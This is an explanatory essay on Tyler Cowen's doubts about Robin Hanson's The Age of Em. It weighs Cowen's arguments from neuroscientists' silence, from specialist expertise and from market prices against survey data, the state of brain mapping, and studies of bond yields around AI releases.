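# Tyler Cowen's Doubts about Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

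## Hanson's book and Cowen's verdict on it

*The Age of Em* is a 2016 book by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about a society in which computer emulations of human brains do almost all the work. Hanson has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Tyler Cowen, an economist at the same university, co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen praised the book there in January 2016 and again in June, when he also said that the future it describes will not happen.

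### The scenario

"Em" is short for brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning it, that behaves as the original would. In a conversation that the writer Andy Fitch printed in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compared the idea to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can either study the old program and write a new one that does the same things, or write an emulator, which makes the new computer work like the old one so that the old program can run on it. Writing the emulator doesn't require knowing how the old program works. In Hanson's proposal, the brain is the old computer, and whatever makes a person think and act as they do is the program.

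Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that three technologies would have to improve first: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each type of brain cell processes signals. The scan would show each cell's location, type and connections. The computer would then run models of all the cells together, so nobody would need a theory of memory or reasoning. With eyes, ears, hands and a mouth attached, the em could hold a conversation or do a job, and it would remember being the person in the scanner. Hanson thinks the earliest scans would probably destroy the original brain.

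Most of the economics comes from copying. In an example from the blogger Scott Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex, a company that wants a thousand good programmers finds one very good programmer and copies her a thousand times, instead of finding a thousand people as it would today. Every other company can do the same. As long as a programmer earns more than she costs to run, somebody profits by making another copy. Each extra copy pushes the wage down until it just covers hardware rent and energy, which is subsistence for an em. Employers would copy only the best workers, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred people. Many copies would exist for a few hours, finish one task, and then end or retire to a slower speed. Hanson expects ems to take this calmly, but *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, describes it as a likely source of conflict.

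Ems can also run faster than people, because more processors let the same model do more in a second. Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, living through about 2.7 years in one ordinary day. He estimates that doubling an em's speed doubles its cost, up to roughly a million times human speed. An em that can no longer earn enough to support itself can save money by slowing down.

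Growth also speeds up. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and the supply of skilled labour partly limits that rate. If factories can make workers as they make machines, growth is limited instead by how long factories take to reproduce their own equipment. Hanson puts that at one to three months for today's machine shops, in a passage Alexander quotes. The *Reason* review gives his baseline as a doubling at least every month, and Hanson (2016), in his summary of *The Age of Em*, wrote that the economy "may double in size every few weeks". Even doubling monthly would multiply the economy by about 17 million in two years.

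Humans lose their jobs in this world. Older machines differ so much from people that each does some tasks better, but an em is a very close substitute for a person, so an em that is better at some jobs is probably better at nearly all of them. Humans start out owning capital, so they live off their investments in the em economy, and as a group they get rich quickly. This doesn't help people who own nothing. When Paula Klein of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy asked how people should prepare, Hanson's advice included making sure that everyone has assets or insurance (Klein 2016, *Q&A With Robin Hanson*).

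In his summary, Hanson says cheap ems will arrive "within perhaps a century", and he still spoke of the next century at a workshop that the Foresight Institute (2023) held seven years later. He told Klein that the change would not come soon but could take as little as five years once it began. The era might last only a calendar year or two, though an em running at the typical speed would experience two thousand years in that time. Something else would then replace it, but Hanson says "I know not what".

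### Conditional forecast and prediction

Much of the quarrel over *The Age of Em* is about whether Hanson is making a prediction or a conditional forecast, which is a claim about what would follow if something happened. An engineer who says that a dam's collapse would flood the town within an hour is making a conditional forecast. Predicting that the dam will collapse requires different evidence.

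Hanson mostly makes conditional forecasts. In the online outline of *The Age of Em*, he describes his main method as assuming that emulations are cheap and applying "standard consensus science" to work out the details. In a passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016), Hanson leaves debates over feasibility and timing to others and looks for "realistic social implications". He also assumes that ems come before any other machine with the full range of human abilities. "I don't know if that's true," he said in a September 2016 interview, transcribed in Fox Business' *Humans, Your Organic Forms Will Soon Be Obsolete* (2016).

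But Hanson also claims that the em world is likely, not just that it would follow from certain assumptions. He called it "a likely scenario" when talking to Klein, and told Fitch that his job "is just to tell you what is likely to happen". He also suggested to Klein that people consider teaching their children to be ready to emigrate to the new civilization, which would be odd advice if he saw the scenario only as an exercise.

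Hanson gave probabilities for different claims, and they are easy to confuse. Horgan asked him whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment. Hanson answered that the scenario may not happen, but that the future matters enough to justify a book on every scenario with at least a one percent chance, and that ems meet that standard. One percent is his minimum for a scenario to deserve a book, so readers can infer very little from it about how likely he thinks ems are.

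The book has two higher figures, which Alexander quotes. Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent overall. These figures suggest that he put the chance of the assumptions holding well above one percent, but they don't give an exact number. If the analysis were worthless wherever the assumptions fail, the chance would be about one in three, since 10 is a third of 30. That estimate is unreliable because both figures are minimums and some of the analysis might apply in a future without ems.

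The interviewer who goes by the name Socrates introduced a podcast by writing that he hoped the scenario was as far from reality as Hanson himself had estimated, "i.e. 1 in 1,000" (Socrates 2016, *The Age of Em*). If that number were the chance of ems arriving, it would contradict what Hanson told Horgan. Fitch has a better explanation. He told Hanson that the book gives odds of less than one in a thousand for a *completely accurate* forecast, and Hanson did not correct him. Such low odds are unavoidable for a book with so much detail. Twenty independent guesses, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, have less than one chance in a thousand of all being right, and *The Age of Em* makes far more than twenty, including how much ems will swear. Hanson defends the book by saying that he seldom builds one detail on another, so a reader can reject many of them and keep most of the book.

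### Cowen's praise and his "no"

Cowen first wrote about Hanson's book on Marginal Revolution, in *The Age of Em, by Robin Hanson* (2016), months before the book was published. The publisher had asked him for a blurb, and one of the two he offered called Hanson "one of our most original and important thinkers". He described the world of uploaded people, or ems, as the book's "ostensible premise", and did not say in the post that he expected ems to exist. He also read the book as a satire on the rest of social science and on how people try to predict the future, as a kind of theology, and as "Straussian commentary on the world we actually live in". The last phrase refers to the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who argued that many great writers hid their real teaching beneath the surface of the text. On this reading, Hanson often describes our own world in disguise, with a few settings changed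 so that the reader sees it afresh.

In June a reader kept asking him whether he did. His reply, *Do I think Robin Hanson's “Age of Em” actually will happen?*, on Marginal Revolution, was "no!" He still thought the book "stimulating and wonderful", but "best not read as a predictive text", and he gave three reasons:

1. The people he knows with expertise in neuroscience have never mentioned such a future to him, and the profession as a whole seems unconvinced and for the most part is not thinking about it.
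2. Those who do predict an age of em claim expertise in several fields around neuroscience, and in his view breadth of that kind is no sign of being right unless it persuades the specialists.
3. Market prices, including those of hundred-year bonds, show no sign that a transformation on this scale is coming.

Cowen called all three "a sort of punting", that is, passing the decision to someone else. He adopted what he took to be the view of neuroscientists and investors, on the ground that outside one's own field deference "is very often the correct response". He did not examine how detailed a scan would have to be, or what it would cost to run a model of a brain. Deference is a respectable policy for a busy economist, but it means that his "no" can be no better informed than the people he defers to, and he says himself that most neuroscientists are not pondering the question.

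The two men may disagree less than the exclamation mark suggests. Cowen gave no probability. Someone who puts the chance of an age of em at 5 percent will answer "no" when asked whether it will happen, but will still agree with Hanson that the chance exceeds the one percent threshold. Cowen probably meant something stronger, since he went on to ask which prices show even "a realistic probability" of ems, but he did not say how small a chance he would accept. Hanson titled his reply on his blog, Overcoming Bias, "Tyler Says Never Ems", which goes further than anything in Cowen's post. He began the reply by defending work from assumptions, arguing that some debates are so stuck that a few people should adopt a reasonable position and see where it leads.

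Cowen's three reasons all concern whether ems will come, not what would happen to wages or growth if they did, so he can consistently recommend the book and reject the forecast. A conditional forecast can teach something even when its condition never comes true. Cowen's January post mentions one such lesson, that much of the world we know depends on "fixed factors", things that nobody can quickly make more of. Skilled workers are an example, because they take two decades to raise and train, which helps keep their pay above subsistence. Hanson's story of the copied worker illustrates this. Alexander, who also doubted that anyone could foresee the future in such detail, liked the book for similar reasons. He called it a tour through almost every science and a manifesto for institutions that Hanson favours, such as prediction markets.

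Hanson could accept some of this. He raised no objection when Fitch introduced the book as less a pointed forecast than a model of how to do serious futurism, and he went on to compare his method with that of economic historians. The moral reading is harder for him to accept. In answer to questions from Caplan, which Econlib (2016) published in June, he insisted that he wrote as "an expert on facts, not on values". He complained to Fitch that people use the future as an excuse to reaffirm their values and care little about what it will be like. Reading *The Age of Em* as a disguised commentary on the present is close to what he was complaining about.

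Caplan doubted that the book is as neutral as Hanson says. He argued that Hanson tacitly assumes that ems are as human as anyone alive today, and that this explains why the book has so little on what becomes of biological people. If Caplan is right, the book contains a moral position for Cowen to find, though perhaps not one that Hanson hid there on purpose. Hanson's denials cannot settle the matter, because a Straussian reader expects the author to deny any hidden meaning. Cowen foresaw the disagreement and wrote that the book is best not read as prediction, "much as Robin might disagree". Hanson told Klein he wanted experts in each field to read the book and say publicly whether he had applied their basic results sensibly, a test that would make little sense for a satire.

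## What neuroscientists think, and how much it should count

Two of Cowen's three reasons for expecting no age of em depend on what neuroscientists think. He wrote that neuroscientists don't talk about ems, and that the people who do haven't persuaded them.

### Silence as evidence

Cowen's point about silence needs two premises:

1. If ems were coming, neuroscientists would see it, and the ones Cowen knows would have mentioned it.
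2. They have not mentioned it.

On Marginal Revolution, Cowen considered whether his acquaintances in neuroscience were "just holding back", and didn't think so. He then described the whole profession as unconvinced and for the most part not pondering the scenario. The difference matters because an economist would have a good reason to reject the case for ems if neuroscientists had examined and rejected it, but if they have never thought about it, he learns mostly that it doesn't come up in their work.

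Hanson replied that Cowen had "spent too much time around media pundits" if he expected to hear a buzz about anything big in the next few centuries. In a second post, "Unauthorized Topics", he gave a reason for the silence that is unrelated to whether ems are coming. He said that academics who join him and his colleagues for lunch are reluctant to state opinions they can't support with academic evidence. He wrote that nobody offers serious opinions on "topics not yet authorized by the proper prestigious people", a line that readers quoted on Overcoming Bias.

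Silence about ems is evidence against them only if it is more likely when ems are not coming than when they are. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Cowen's friends would never mention ems if ems were impossible. If ems were ten years away, laboratories would be hiring and investors would be calling, so the chance of silence might be 5 percent. Someone who had put the chance of ems arriving in ten years at 20 percent should then lower it to about 1.5 percent. If ems were a century away, the chance of silence might be 75 percent, and someone who had put the chance of that at 20 percent should lower it only to 19 percent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar contrast. Cowen's observation is good evidence that ems won't arrive in the next decade or two, but very weak evidence about the next hundred years.

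Hanson's forecast was "within perhaps a century", so neuroscientists' silence in 2016 does little to weaken it. In his reply, though, he extended the period from one century to "the next few". A technology due by about 2116 should have a large and widely discussed research effort behind it well before then. If neuroscientists are still silent in 2070, Cowen's argument will be much stronger than it was when he made it.

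The explanation that neuroscientists avoid unauthorised topics would account equally well for their silence about telepathy, so it can remove a piece of evidence against ems but can't provide any in favour. One commenter on Overcoming Bias listed other motives that keep experts from speculating, including fear for their reputations and absorption in immediate problems. The commenter also suggested that experts are more aware than outsiders of how much work remains, and so tend to assume the goal will never be reached. That suggestion is awkward for Hanson, because a sense of how much work remains is a large part of expertise.

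Neuroscientists have become more willing to discuss the subject since 2016. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists speakers from Caltech and the Simons Foundation alongside Hanson. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, Middlebrooks (2025) brought together five specialists, including researchers from Google and the Allen Institute, to discuss reading a memory from a dead brain's wiring. Ila Fiete, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that she thinks "consciousness transfer could be possible".

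Cowen was right that most neuroscientists work on something other than brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards it, and probably no more than 5,000 including everyone in overlapping areas.

### Breadth, specialists and science fiction

Cowen's other argument from expertise concerns the people who forecast ems. He gave little weight to their breadth of knowledge, in computer science and physics for example, unless they could convince the specialists. He didn't see that happening, and he didn't think neuroscience was so corrupt or politicised that bias could explain neuroscientists' indifference. He did see em forecasters as sharing "an early love of science fiction", and he called science fiction a very valuable enterprise.

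Hanson fits the description. He has no degree in neuroscience, and on The Jim Rutt Show he counted himself among people with "excessively wide interests and backgrounds". He answered Cowen by dividing up the question. In "Tyler Says Never Ems", he wrote that he was "happy to accept neuroscientist expertise", but mainly on how hard it is to scan brain cells and model them on computers. By the same logic, engineers should judge the future price of computers and economists the wages of workers who can be copied. No profession covers all of this, so somebody has to combine the answers. A commenter on Overcoming Bias wondered whom Cowen would accept as an authority on ems, and it is hard to think of a candidate who isn't a generalist.

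Hanson concedes more with this division than he may have intended. Of the three technologies his scenario needs, only cheap computers lie outside neuroscience. So the word "mainly" leaves most of the question of whether ems will come to neuroscientists, and leaves Hanson the question of what would happen afterwards, which Cowen wasn't disputing.

A better defence of the generalists comes from Anders Sandberg, who wrote an influential 2008 roadmap for brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, on aleph.se, Sandberg observed that reasoning about the future of a field often takes different expertise from working in it. He was warning readers not to expect too much from economists, but the point applies to neuroscientists too. A researcher who traces neurons for a living knows which steps are slow today, but may have no special insight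 into what those steps will cost in sixty years. Sandberg also thought that Hanson had spent too little effort on showing that ems are plausible, and convincing the specialists would require that effort.

The remark about science fiction is fair as a description. Sandberg's own review likens *The Age of Em* to an author's first science fiction novel and offers three examples for comparison. An early love of such novels makes agreement among forecasters weaker evidence, though it doesn't make their forecasts wrong. If ten people who think brain emulation is feasible all met the idea as teenagers in the same few books, their agreement is closer to a single opinion than to ten independent ones.

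### What neuroscientists answer when asked

To show how much he still admired Hanson's book, Cowen quoted the *Wall Street Journal* review, which called it "comprehensive and not put-downable", apparently without noticing that the reviewer, Daniel Levitin, was a neuroscientist. In the passages that Hanson reprinted in Overcoming Bias' *Wall Street Journal on Age of Em*, Levitin wrote that Hanson had anticipated every one of his objections, and that he hoped ems would come soon. He found one weak point. If people were anywhere near emulating a human brain, he would expect them to have already emulated an ant's, "or Venus fly traps or even tree bark".

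In a comment under Hanson's reply to Cowen, someone who is almost certainly Levitin goes further. He agrees with Hanson that ems are a matter of "when, not if", and thinks that most neuroscientists would too. He adds that several passages of his review were cut for space, and quotes what he had written about timing: "I'm only quibbling about the time scale not the substance of the prediction." The comment mentions "my review", and another commenter on Overcoming Bias attributed the same view to Levitin by name. This puts one specialist on Hanson's side, but his claim about most neuroscientists was a guess, and for several years nobody had data to check it.

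For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed two groups of neuroscientists by email between August and October 2024. The smaller group had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 of the 273 people reached responded. The larger group had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 responded.

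The questionnaire defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the internal causal structure of the original so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. This is very similar to Hanson's em. Respondents then estimated the probability that an emulation reproducing an individual animal's long-term memory behaviour "could in theory be created". The median answer was 40 percent when the question assumed that scientists had a complete structural map of that animal's brain, but recordings of brain activity only from other members of its species. The median was 62 percent when they also had recordings from the animal itself.

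Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of three species. These were the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a tiny worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist in the sample gives even odds to a human emulation by around 2116, a century after Hanson's book was published and about the time he had in mind. Only about one respondent in ten put the chance of ever achieving it below 10 percent. "Unconvinced" describes these neuroscientists poorly. They had opinions about emulation all along and presumably had little occasion to mention them, as Hanson supposed.

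The result supports Hanson less than it appears to. The question covers even a single emulated human at any price, whereas an age of em needs emulations that cost less to run than a worker earns. Nobody asked the respondents whether ems would take over the economy, and Cowen's complaint was about ems as "the dominant form of civilization".

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent was 62 percent sure that an emulation could be made even in theory, with recordings from the living animal, but 90 percent sure that a human emulation would exist by 2200. Some respondents may have had other methods or a looser definition of emulation in mind, and a few complained in their comments that the term was ambiguous. The form also offered no date between 2200 and "Never", so anyone thinking of 2300 had to choose one of those two. The dates are better evidence that neuroscientists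 don't rule out ems than evidence of when ems will arrive.

The respondents may not be representative, since only 12.1 percent of the engram researchers and 7.3 percent of the conference group answered the survey. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that their invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to respond. But about a quarter of those who started the survey didn't finish, and the comparison between finishers and quitters covers age, education and similar traits, not their views on emulation. COSYNE also attracts people who build models of brains, who may be readier than other neuroscientists to believe that a model can be complete. Two of the survey's authors have a stake in the subject. Emil Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports preserving people after death in the hope of reviving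 them, and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on how and why to abolish death.

Cowen consulted people he knows, but two further results show why a handful of friends is a bad sample of this profession, even if all of them speak freely. When respondents estimated the chance that a well-preserved brain would still hold decodable memories, their answers clustered near 10 percent and near 75 percent, so rather few were close to the median of 41 percent. Respondents also guessed what others would say, and their guesses correlated strongly with their own opinions (0.76). A neuroscientist from the sceptical cluster would therefore probably have told Cowen that the profession is sceptical, while one from the other cluster, like Levitin, would have told him the opposite.

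### How far emulation has got

Even Hanson accepts neuroscientists' authority on scanning and modelling, where the evidence is firmer than anyone's guess about 2125. Levitin's ant is a useful benchmark. Nobody has emulated an ant, but researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in an insect brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count finished maps of this kind, called connectomes, for the brain of an adult female fruit fly and for the whole central nervous system of a male. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many.

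Between fly and human, the maps cover only fragments. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The work took seven years. According to the Allen Institute's *The Digital Brain*, Francis Crick, a discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote in 1979 that such a reconstruction was impossible. Crick had turned to neuroscience by then, so an eminent scientist's prediction about his own field proved wrong within fifty years. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders had fully checked 104 by 2025.

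Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome of 1986 to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, mostly because of faster microscopes and AI that traces the cells. At $100 each, the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to reconstruct. If the cost per neuron fell by the same proportion again, the total would be about $50 billion. Both totals are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish and take more proofreading.

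A map is also only the start. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which Stanford's Andreas Tolias and colleagues built by training a model on the brain activity of mice watching action films. The twin predicts how the neurons will respond to new images. It is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, because it learned to match the neurons' activity without copying the wiring that causes it.

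Models built on real wiring diagrams do less, but they are closer to what Hanson needs. Worm models reproduce some basic behaviours inside a simulated body, and a model of the whole fly brain correctly predicts which neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that this kind of feeding is an instinct shared by every fly. An em has to remember its own childhood, but as of 2025 no model had recovered even one learned memory from a particular animal's brain.

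Computer hardware is the smallest of the difficulties. Researchers have already run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, though with simplified cells and without a real brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single top-end chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs one or two terabytes.

The harder problem is finding out what each neuron does. Electron microscopes show a cell's shape and connections but very little of its chemistry, which helps determine how strong each connection is. A neuroscientist interviewed by the McGovern Institute concluded that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Most respondents to the 2024 survey would probably agree, since a majority thought reading a memory from a static brain would require knowing the types and locations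 of at least some individual molecules. Newer methods swell the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve it, and they preserve some of this chemistry, but nobody has yet used them to map a whole brain at the level of single connections.

The other way to learn what neurons do is to record them in a living animal, but the limits on doing so may be permanent. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best efforts reach about half of the nervous system in the worm and about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish, too slowly to catch individual signals. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or 1 percent. Dead tissue can be imaged slowly, whereas recording has to keep the brain alive, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Anyone building an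 em would therefore have to work out what each cell does from its structure, using knowledge of cell types gained from other brains. Hanson's recipe assumes this. Neuroscientists gave 40 percent to the version of the survey question that matches his recipe, compared with 62 percent for another version.

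## Whether market prices show an age of em coming

Cowen's third reason for his "no" was that investors don't seem to expect ems. If an age of em were coming fairly soon, he argued on Marginal Revolution, it should "affect lots of prices now". He saw no sign of this in the prices of hundred-year bonds, and he saw no bubbles in energy companies or in firms that might produce ems, like the speculation in internet grocery delivery in 1999 and 2000.

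Economists call this kind of reasoning backward induction, which means starting from an expected later event and working back to what people should be paying now. If everyone knew that a plot of land would jump in price in 2050, people would want to own it in 2049. That would raise the 2049 price, which would give them a reason to buy in 2048, and so on back to the present. Today's price would rise by less than the eventual jump, because a buyer gives up interest while waiting. At 4 percent interest, a $100 gain is worth about $31 today if it is thirty years away, and about $4 if it is eighty years away. Cowen allowed for this discounting but still expected to see an effect.

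Cowen aimed the argument at Hanson in particular, who he says believes that "market prices are the best arbiter of truth". Hanson has worked since 1988 on prediction markets, in which people bet on an event and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens sells for 7 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a 7 percent chance. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he was a principal architect of the first prediction market inside a company, at Xanadu in 1990, and of the first on the web, the Foresight Exchange, in 1994. He later helped design one for DARPA, the US military's research agency. He has also proposed "futarchy", a form of government based on prediction markets, so he can't easily dismiss market prices when they count against his own book.

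Still, Hanson specialises in markets set up to answer a particular question. He was the first to write in detail about creating and subsidising them, and nobody would need to subsidise them if ordinary trading already gave good estimates on every important topic. He could trust a market on the question "Will ems exist by 2100?" and, without contradicting himself, doubt that government bond prices reveal the answer. Cowen did not mention any market set up to answer a particular question.

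### Growth, interest rates and a hundred-year bond

Bonds are a sensible place to look, because expected growth should affect interest rates. The usual formula is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation), ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises or falls, and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow. Lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. A risk of extinction has a similar effect through ρ, since nobody needs savings after the end of the world.

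If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Hanson's economy, which doubles every month or so, would push the rate above 800 percent a year.

But a bond reflects those rates only if its payments come after the change, and investors value distant payments much less than early ones. Take a hundred-year bond that costs $100 and pays $4 a year, a yield of 4 percent. If yields stay the same, the bond will still be worth $100 in year T, so everything it pays after that year is worth $100 × 1.04^-T today. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that ems arrive in year T and make all later payments worthless.

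| Year ems might arrive | Share of today's price from later payments | Fall in price | Rise in yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31% | 3.1% | 0.13 |
| 80 | 4.3% | 0.43% | 0.02 |

The last column follows from the one before it because this bond's price falls by roughly 24.5 percent for each percentage point its yield rises.

The example assumes that ems can arrive in only one possible year, that nothing else changes before then, and that investors demand no extra return for risk. "Worthless" is a slight exaggeration, because where investors can double their money every month, a payment due in a year is worth about one four-thousandth of the same payment today.

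Real forecasts spread the chance of ems over many years. The median dates from the 2024 survey of neuroscientists give even odds of a human emulation by 2125. If investors in 2016 had shared those dates and had expected the first emulation to start an age of em at once, the yield on this bond would have been roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher. Nobody could pick out a difference that small by looking at the yield, because real interest rates move by much more for other reasons. The US thirty-year real rate, for example, rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6 percent at the end of the year, for reasons unrelated to ems.

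Cowen's argument therefore has force against anyone who expects ems within two or three decades and thinks investors agree, but very little against Hanson's timetable of a century or more.

In February 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold a hundred-year bond that is even less informative than the one in the example. It was borrowing heavily at the time to pay for AI. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026) describes the bond as the first of its kind from a technology firm since the dot-com era. City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* puts the yield at about 6 percent, only slightly above that of the British government's long-dated debt, and reports strong demand from insurers and pension funds. At 6 percent, payments after year 80 make up less than 1 percent of the price, so a pension fund can buy the bond without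 any opinion about the year 2106.

### Other reasons prices might miss ems

A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked for evidence that markets had anticipated the internet a hundred years ahead. He thought they hadn't done so even by 1993, although the engineer Vannevar Bush had foreseen something like it decades earlier. This is a fair point about technology shares, and Cowen's own example supports it, since investors bid up internet grocers only once such companies existed. The point is weaker for bonds, because the internet never made the economy grow at anything like the rate Hanson describes, so there was much less growth for interest rates to reflect.

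Traders also have little reason to correct a small error about a distant event. Someone who thinks the bond in the example is 3.1 percent too expensive can borrow it, sell it, and wait for the price to fall, but he owes the lender $4 a year while he waits. If the cash from the sale earns only 3.5 percent, he loses 50 cents a year, and after a little more than six years he has lost more than he hoped to gain. He makes money only if other investors change their minds before then.

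Finally, nobody can buy an asset that pays off only if ems arrive. The commenter who brought up the internet also expected machine learning to transform the world within a few decades, but he didn't know what to bet on, so his opinion "does not enter the market as information". Interest rates, by contrast, respond to too many things. They should rise if investors expect an em economy or equally fast growth from AI that learns from data, or if they see a serious risk of extinction. Low rates still support Cowen's doubts, because they count against all three. The ambiguity would matter more if rates rose sharply, because nobody could tell whether ems were the reason.

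### The same test applied to AI

Economists have since examined Cowen's kind of argument much more carefully for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) defined the good outcome as growth above 30 percent a year and the bad outcome as human extinction. The prospect of either should raise real interest rates. Share prices are a poorer guide, because extinction would make shares worthless, and even fast growth has an unclear effect because it raises both profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

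Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates in two sets of data. In the first, yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada were compared with later economic growth. The second covered a larger group of countries, with real rates calculated using thirty years of professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out how low interest rates were. Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a yield of minus 2.4 percent, and Austria's hundred-year bond yielded less than 3 percent even before subtracting inflation. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, they estimated, traders were missing about $1 trillion in profit in US government bonds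 alone. That potential profit is a good answer to the claim that nobody has a reason to correct such prices, at least when the event is close.

Cowen has expressed conflicting views on this kind of evidence. Chow and colleagues cite what they call his Third Law, that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong", and admit to breaking it. But in a column for the Deccan Herald, Cowen claimed that a true AI boom would raise real interest rates "for a considerable period of time". He called this counterintuitive, because rates had been falling for four decades while the world grew richer.

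Real interest rates have risen since the forum post. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the US thirty-year real rate was 2.75 percent by 31 March 2026, the highest in twenty to twenty-five years. He thought this was still within historical norms and far from what a market expecting 30 percent growth would produce. He said rates are evidence against explosive growth in the next five or ten years, perhaps twenty, but growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect from them. When his host asked whether the eventual death of the universe should raise rates today, Halperin replied that it would affect only loans that run that long. Likewise, ems in 2116 would affect only loans that run until then, and the longest US government bonds run for thirty years.

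Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, measured how US government bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points between fifteen trading days before a release and fifteen days after it. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if a release made fast growth or extinction seem more likely.

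Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 in a new version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, in July 2026. Yields at some maturities still fell by more than 0.1 points. To test whether this could be luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes around those. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result for the fifteen-day window had a p-value of 0.039, which means that chance alone would produce something so extreme about 4 percent of the time. For a thirty-day window the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out luck.

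The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this means that an average release made investors expect either annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, to be about 0.1 percentage points lower. Both are strange reactions to faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi offer other explanations, for example that AI enriches heavy savers, who then buy more bonds.

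The pattern may also depend on which models they counted. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also calculated that the original estimates, added together, would mean that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points. That is a large effect to attribute to product launches, given that actual yields averaged about 4.25 percent. With so few releases and so much other news, these results suggest that investors may be paying attention to AI, but they don't reliably show what investors expect from it.

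Theory doesn't settle whether interest rates would rise or fall, either. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled an economy where households' shares of automated labour depend on their wealth when the technology arrives. Competition for wealth raised one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, against about 3 percent without it. He used a different model in a paper a year later, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), and found that the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year.

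The newer model matters for Cowen's argument because unequal gains, which can hold interest rates down, are central to Hanson's scenario. A worker who expected his wages to disappear soon would save as much as possible, which would push interest rates down. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy, who would expect to become even richer and so would save less. Which group matters more is an open question. The 11 percent growth in Maresca's model is also tiny compared with the growth in Hanson's scenario.

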